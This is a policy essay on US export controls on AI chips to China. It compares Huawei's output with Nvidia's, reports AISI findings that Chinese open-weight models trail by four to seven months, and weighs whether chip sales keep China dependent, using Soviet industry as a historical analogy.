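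Chip counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because each Nvidia chip does much more computation. The Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as the 950DT, though that format suits Nvidia particularly well. The Wall Street Journal puts the gap between the companies' best chips at about four times. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million. This puts Huawei's output at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent at the upper end of the uncertainty range. McGuire, whose estimates are from late 2025, got 5 per cent for that year even in his high case.

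Epoch AI and McGuire both expect the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to widen. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's will be about 17.5 times as fast in 2027, and McGuire forecasts 17 times. These estimates may already be too high. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. If that chip appears in early 2027 with twice the speed of the 950, as planned, Nvidia's lead will be closer to nine times than seventeen. Huawei also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

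Limited memory explains most of Huawei's shortfall in computing power now, but weaker processors will account for more of it over time. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total gap in computing power of nearly 200 times. By 2028, Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total gap of about 100 times. So even if the Chinese memory maker CXMT does very well, weaker processors will keep Huawei far behind.

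Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the company planned to ship a system with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In systems this large, data often has to cross several shared links to reach a distant chip, leaving processors idle until it arrives. Good software can reduce this idle time, but Huawei's is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from the company's engineers, but it never completed a training run on them and went back to Nvidia.

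The 950DT compares better with the B300 when price is taken into account. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, a buyer gets the same memory bandwidth per dollar from both. Memory bandwidth matters for running trained models, and DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, was designed to run well on Ascend chips.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia understates China's AI computing power, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips and China has many Nvidia chips, some licensed and some smuggled. The stockbroker Bernstein estimated that China had 14 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025. That gap is still very large, but the figure is several times what Huawei's output alone would give.

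### What Chinese developers say about computing

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek again described its limited computing power as a handicap in a technical paper of December 2025. By mid-2026 Liang was telling investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones and that their hardware and software were fine. He thought the one remaining problem was a shortage of manufacturing capacity, which would hold China back until 2028 and ease after about five years. His confidence in the hardware and software is odd, given that DeepSeek had given up on training with Ascend chips, but his view of the shortage is widely shared.

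At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, a founder of the AI company Zhipu, said that the gap with American models might be widening. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing, while OpenAI could devote vast amounts of it to research. Developers who want more chips have a reason to complain. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a February 2025 meeting at which Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, assured Xi Jinping that his worries about the lack of advanced Chinese chips had eased. Ren had the opposite incentive from the developers.

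The forecast from SMIC, the foundry, is closer to the developers' view than to Ren's. Zhao Haijun, its co-chief executive, said in November 2026 that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028, and that computing chips might stay scarce after that (Global Times, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

### A lag of four to seven months

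Chinese models are surprisingly good given such a large gap in computing. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of the best open-weight ones, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that they performed like the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models.

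AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on these problems. The second was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours in total. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than another Anthropic model that had not been the best model of its time.

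AISI tested only two models and warns against drawing conclusions about anything except cyber skills. It had also just recorded some of its largest jumps ever, from two American models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and neither Chinese model came close to them. A lag in months measures the age of the American model that a Chinese one can match, not how much better the newest American model is. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the model beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on exploiting software flaws.

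Critics of the controls can still make a good case from these results. The lag shortened while the gap in chips grew, which would be unexpected if chips determined the lag. On this view, the controls have cost American companies sales, led Chinese developers to economize and given SMIC and Huawei a captive market. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* makes this argument for the Chinese state, citing SMIC's profits, which more than doubled in a year. But SMIC earned them by selling everything it could make during a shortage, so they don't show that Chinese developers have enough chips.

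Supporters reply that a short lag is easy to maintain for a while without much computing. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's computing could match the leader's model about 21 months later with those methods alone. Chinese developers took four to seven months, so something else must have helped. They may have put more of their computing into a few leading models and kept less for research and customers, or trained on smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. They could also have used distillation, which means training a model on a better one's answers. The Decoder suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's results. Distillation can reproduce many of the better model's strengths with less computing than it took to develop them, but the resulting model has trouble surpassing the original.

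If that is right, the lag mostly measures how fast Chinese developers can follow, and computing power matters more for who leads and how many people can use the models. The evidence fits this explanation better than the claim that chips don't matter. The explanation also implies that the controls have so far set back the quality of Chinese models by months at most, much less than their supporters hoped in 2022.

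The controls had a larger effect on hardware. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That is more than three times as many chips as it is now expected to make, and they would have been better on average. The estimate is an upper limit, because without the controls Chinese companies would have bought Nvidia's chips instead, leaving Huawei with far fewer customers.

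Chinese companies are losing most of what had softened the effect of the controls. Huawei has nearly used up its foreign dies and memory, and since November 2026 Chinese companies have needed American approval to rent large numbers of chips abroad. If the best Chinese models are still only four to seven months behind in 2028, it will be hard to argue that the chip shortage is holding them back.

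## Whether sales keep a rival dependent

Huawei can't make enough AI chips for its Chinese customers, and for years Nvidia was eager to sell them the rest. Supporters argue that these sales would also hold Huawei back, because Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to fund the development of Chinese ones.

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, made this argument more often than anyone. In April he told an interviewer that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on the H200, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Howard Lutnick, the commerce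 secretary, had been blunter, saying on television in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. President Trump instead cited jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

### How selling is supposed to work

The argument depends on Chinese companies preferring Nvidia's chips, and they clearly do. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export limits, with a combined list price of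 over $35 billion.

For sales to keep China dependent, Nvidia has to take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Designing a chip and writing its software costs about the same whether the company sells ten thousand chips or a million, so a chipmaker with few customers has to charge more or spend less on its next design. It also gets fewer reports of faults from users. French cotton spinners grew when Napoleon's blockade kept out British yarn, and supporters of chip sales expect the opposite for Chinese chipmakers when Nvidia can sell freely.

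Software is supposed to keep customers loyal to Nvidia, because developers who leave have to rewrite and test the code they wrote for CUDA. DeepSeek's failure to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests that switching is hard. A Chinese chip therefore has to be enough better or cheaper than Nvidia's to justify switching.

If selling advanced chips to a rival keeps it dependent on them, Nvidia earns money for research and the American government can threaten to cut off the supply in a crisis. That threat wouldn't work against a country that never came to rely on the chips.

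### Why sales might not create dependence

Opponents of the sales, such as Dario Amodei, expect Beijing to build a chip industry whatever Nvidia does. In January 2026 China was preparing up to $70 billion of new incentives for its semiconductor companies, according to Patria.cz's *Největší trh světa pootevírá dveře*. Chipmakers with that much support can survive losing many customers.

During a shortage, imports may not reduce Chinese chipmakers' sales. The chipmakers sell either all they can make or whatever demand is left after imports, whichever is smaller. Suppose Chinese customers want 3 million chips a year and Chinese factories can make 1.5 million. The factories will sell everything they make unless imports exceed 1.5 million. If imports reach 2 million, the factories' sales fall to 1 million. Imports below 1.5 million would still lower prices and therefore the chipmakers' profits.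 As Chinese factories expand, an imported chip will become more likely to replace a Chinese one, but Beijing will also have less need to allow imports.

By allowing H200 sales, the United States would give Chinese developers more computing power now in the hope of weakening Huawei later. The H200 is around six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026). CUDA also ties customers to Nvidia less tightly when they run finished models than when they train new ones, so a company can train a model on Nvidia's chips and then adapt it to run on Huawei's.

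The threat to stop the supply is also partly self-defeating, because the more a country depends on the seller's chips, the more reason its government has to build a home chip industry. That industry is insurance against losing the supply, and is worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance each year that the seller stops the supply, *L* is the resulting loss and *C* is the industry's yearly cost. With invented figures of $300 billion for *L* and $30 billion for *C*, the insurance is worth having if *p* is above 10 per cent. If further sales make the country twice as dependent, *L* doubles and the threshold falls to 5 per cent.

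### Imported chemical plants in the Soviet Union

The Soviet chemical industry is a good historical test because it bought Western equipment for twenty years and kept needing more. Gustafson (1981) discusses it in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, drawing on Philip Hanson's work on the same imports. When the purchases began in the late 1950s, the Soviets had almost no experience manufacturing the synthetic fibres and plastics that Western companies had developed since the war. They bought whole plants to make these products, as well as fertilisers and synthetic rubber.

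Soviet imports of chemical equipment from developed Western countries rose from 84 million rubles in 1970 to 1.3 billion in 1978, before adjusting for inflation. By then Western equipment accounted for at least two-thirds of Soviet output of polyethylene, polypropylene, polyester fibre and acrylic fibre. The Soviets had trained many more chemists and opened new research institutes, but their own technology still lagged. In 1974 they completed a polyethylene plant in Byelorussia with East German help. It won a State Prize two years later, but Western companies were already developing a more productive low-pressure process.

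Gustafson concluded that reliance on imports had "inhibited" Soviet research in the newer branches of chemistry, and that the industry could keep advancing at the same rate only by importing more. Supporters of chip sales hope for a similar result. Hanson argued that Soviet planners had not meant the imports to go on for so long, so a country can apparently become dependent without choosing to. But the evidence that imports harmed Soviet research is fairly thin. Gustafson relied a good deal on the Byelorussian plant and on British and German businessmen who told researchers that the plant was typical.

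Soviet industry was also slow to adopt Soviet inventions, so it is hard to blame imports for its conservatism, and buying less from the West would hardly have cured it. Soviet engineers developed advances in the continuous casting of steel, for example, and Japanese companies built two plants under Soviet licence while the Soviet steel ministry had still not adopted the advances. Soviet scientists also invented explosion welding, but Soviet factories outside hydropower and nuclear power took more than 15 years to accept it.

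The Soviet truck industry also bought a lot of Western technology, but it did not become dependent in the same way. It already had long experience when its latest round of purchases began in 1966. Soviet engineers designed the eight-tonne Kama truck themselves, planned the factory and built its workshops, and used Western equipment to fill the gaps. Gustafson's explanation is that an industry with strong skills of its own gets more out of foreign technology and is better able to make further advances itself. The chemical industry started with few such skills, and its imports probably worsened this weakness without causing it.

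China's chip designers look more like the Soviet truck makers. As *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out, Chinese companies have been much better than Soviet ones at absorbing foreign technology and innovating with it. Japan is another reason not to rely on the chemical case. Its companies bought Western technology on a large scale after the Second World War and then became formidable competitors.

The chemical imports also gave Washington very little leverage. In 1978 American companies supplied only about 3 per cent of the chemical equipment the Soviets bought from developed Western countries. When President Carter suspended licences for high-technology exports in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet chemical industry could still buy from West Germany, France or Japan. The United States has a much stronger position in AI chips, because the obvious alternative to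 Nvidia outside China is AMD, which is also American.

A government that starts a programme because of an embargo may keep it going after the shortage has ended. Soviet work on synthetic diamonds is a small example. The Soviet government made them a high priority because of a Western embargo on industrial diamonds, and the work continued after Soviet geologists found large natural diamond fields in Siberia in 1954 and 1955. A research institute founded in 1948 produced its first synthetic diamonds in 1960, and mass production became possible in 1965.

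### The H20 and the H200

By the time Nvidia offered China the H200, Beijing had seen how quickly American policy could change. Nvidia had designed an earlier chip, the H20, to stay within the export limits, but the Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction offended senior Chinese officials, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. According to a Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews, Beijing also stopped its biggest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China, and claimed that Chinese chips were now as good.

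On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy the H200 if the American government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions on 15 January. An exporter could send China at most half as many chips of a given model as it had shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter had to certify that American orders would not be delayed and that the sales would not take factory capacity away from American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each batch, and Chinese buyers had to check who was using the chips remotely.

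These conditions fit badly with a plan to make China dependent. A seller that wants to take over a market should offer plenty of chips at a low price, but the rule limited the quantity and a separate tariff added to the cost. The bureau was also trying to protect American customers and America's lead in computing while opening the market.

The US government collected its share as a 25 per cent tariff when the chips entered the country on their way from Taiwan to China. This detour apparently made Beijing more suspicious. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States.

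Beijing's own policy shifted several times. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia that they wanted more than 200,000 H200s, and in January 2026 China was reportedly planning to allow some purchases for commercial use but keep the chips out of the armed forces, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, was complaining that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). In March Beijing seemed to have given full approval, and Nvidia restarted its H200 production line. By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they were holding back after guidance from Beijing.

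Kessler told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should prefer Chinese chips to run them. Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s in August, on condition that they use them in Hong Kong, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026). CNA says China later let some H200s into the mainland.

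| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | Nearly 900,000 |
| H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s obtained by each of several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 |

The first figure comes from licensing data that a congressional committee released, and the others come from anonymous sources. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At about $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. That figure covers all Hopper chips, including the H200. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the sources may have overestimated their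 number.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The announcement came five days after Huang resigned and a day after the new American rule on overseas data centres, while Beijing was still blocking most deliveries. Any of these could have contributed to the halt.

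Washington did not withdraw its permission. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in the policy, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. In early December a congressional committee revealed that Nvidia had asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the proposed licence conditions and that both had suggested edits. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the Commerce Department had adopted any of the edits.

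### A buyer that refuses to depend

The Chinese government wouldn't let its companies depend on Nvidia, though they were willing to. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted the chips enough to help edit the conditions of sale, and other buyers were paying three times the previous year's price for servers. Beijing could still protect Huawei by withholding permission to import the chips. The American government can't make China accept them, however many it allows Nvidia to offer.

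Beijing's reported preference for using Nvidia chips to train models and Chinese chips to run them was shrewd. Huawei's chips are weakest at training, so that is where imports help Chinese developers most and take the fewest customers from Huawei. Chinese chips are already useful for running models, which is a large and growing market. If Beijing can enforce the distinction, China gets much of the benefit of the H200 and Huawei keeps the customers it most needs. The distinction will be hard to enforce because a company can use the same H200 to train models and to run them.

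China can threaten the United States too, because it supplies critical minerals that American manufacturers need. Under the 2025 trade truce, the United States was to hold off on new technology controls while China kept supplying those minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. An American president who stopped chip sales in a crisis would have to expect trouble with that supply.

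None of this shows what would have happened if the United States had gone on selling its best chips without interruption. Huang says Nvidia once had 95 per cent of the Chinese market. Huawei was already a good designer of AI chips in those years, but most Chinese developers had little reason to buy from it, so open sales may well have kept its business small. By 2026 Washington had cut off Huawei, restricted Nvidia's best chips, and then stopped and restarted sales of the H20. So Chinese officials had good reason to doubt that any supply would last, and the earlier controls may have led them to refuse the H200.

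However, China wanted its own chips before any of these decisions, and its government had been subsidising the industry for years before 2022. If sales had continued uninterrupted, Huawei would probably have sold far fewer AI chips by 2026, while Chinese developers would have had far more computing power. Beijing might still have started limiting imports once Huawei's chips were good enough. The H200 offer came too late to test these predictions.

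### What lost sales cost American companies

Nvidia's losses in China have been large, but small compared with its other business. When Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments, because it had made the chip for China and had few other customers for it. Its share of the Chinese market has fallen almost to zero, and Huang has estimated that AI chips in China could bring in up to $50 billion in the coming years. But Financial Express (2026) reported that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, and the $2.4 billion of licensed sales was only about 2 per cent of that. The American government's 25 per cent share of those sales would have been at most around $600 million.

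The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule on overseas data centres could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. That would be between a tenth and a seventh of Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue at the time. The article also reports Kress's statement that the rule would not affect total revenue, because customers were already waiting for more chips than Nvidia could supply. The two claims may be compatible if Jefferies was counting lost sales to the customers affected by the rule and Kress was assuming that others would buy those chips. Kress had a reason to reassure investors, but Nvidia's chips were in fact in short supply.

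Nvidia therefore seems unlikely to need Chinese money for its research. It made a profit of $65.3 billion in that quarter alone. If the shortage ended, every lost Chinese order would reduce its revenue, and the argument would be stronger.

Companies without other customers waiting to buy have suffered more. Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. They found in 2024 that the suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent on average after the controls were announced, which cut their combined market value by about $130 billion. The suppliers' bank lending, profits and employment also fell, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced the lost business with customers at home or in friendly countries. The $130 billion reflects investors' expectations rather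 than lost sales, but the fall in profits and employment suggests that investors were right to worry.

American companies would lose much more if Chinese chipmakers used their protected home market to win customers in other countries. Huawei will find that difficult as long as it can't make enough chips for China.
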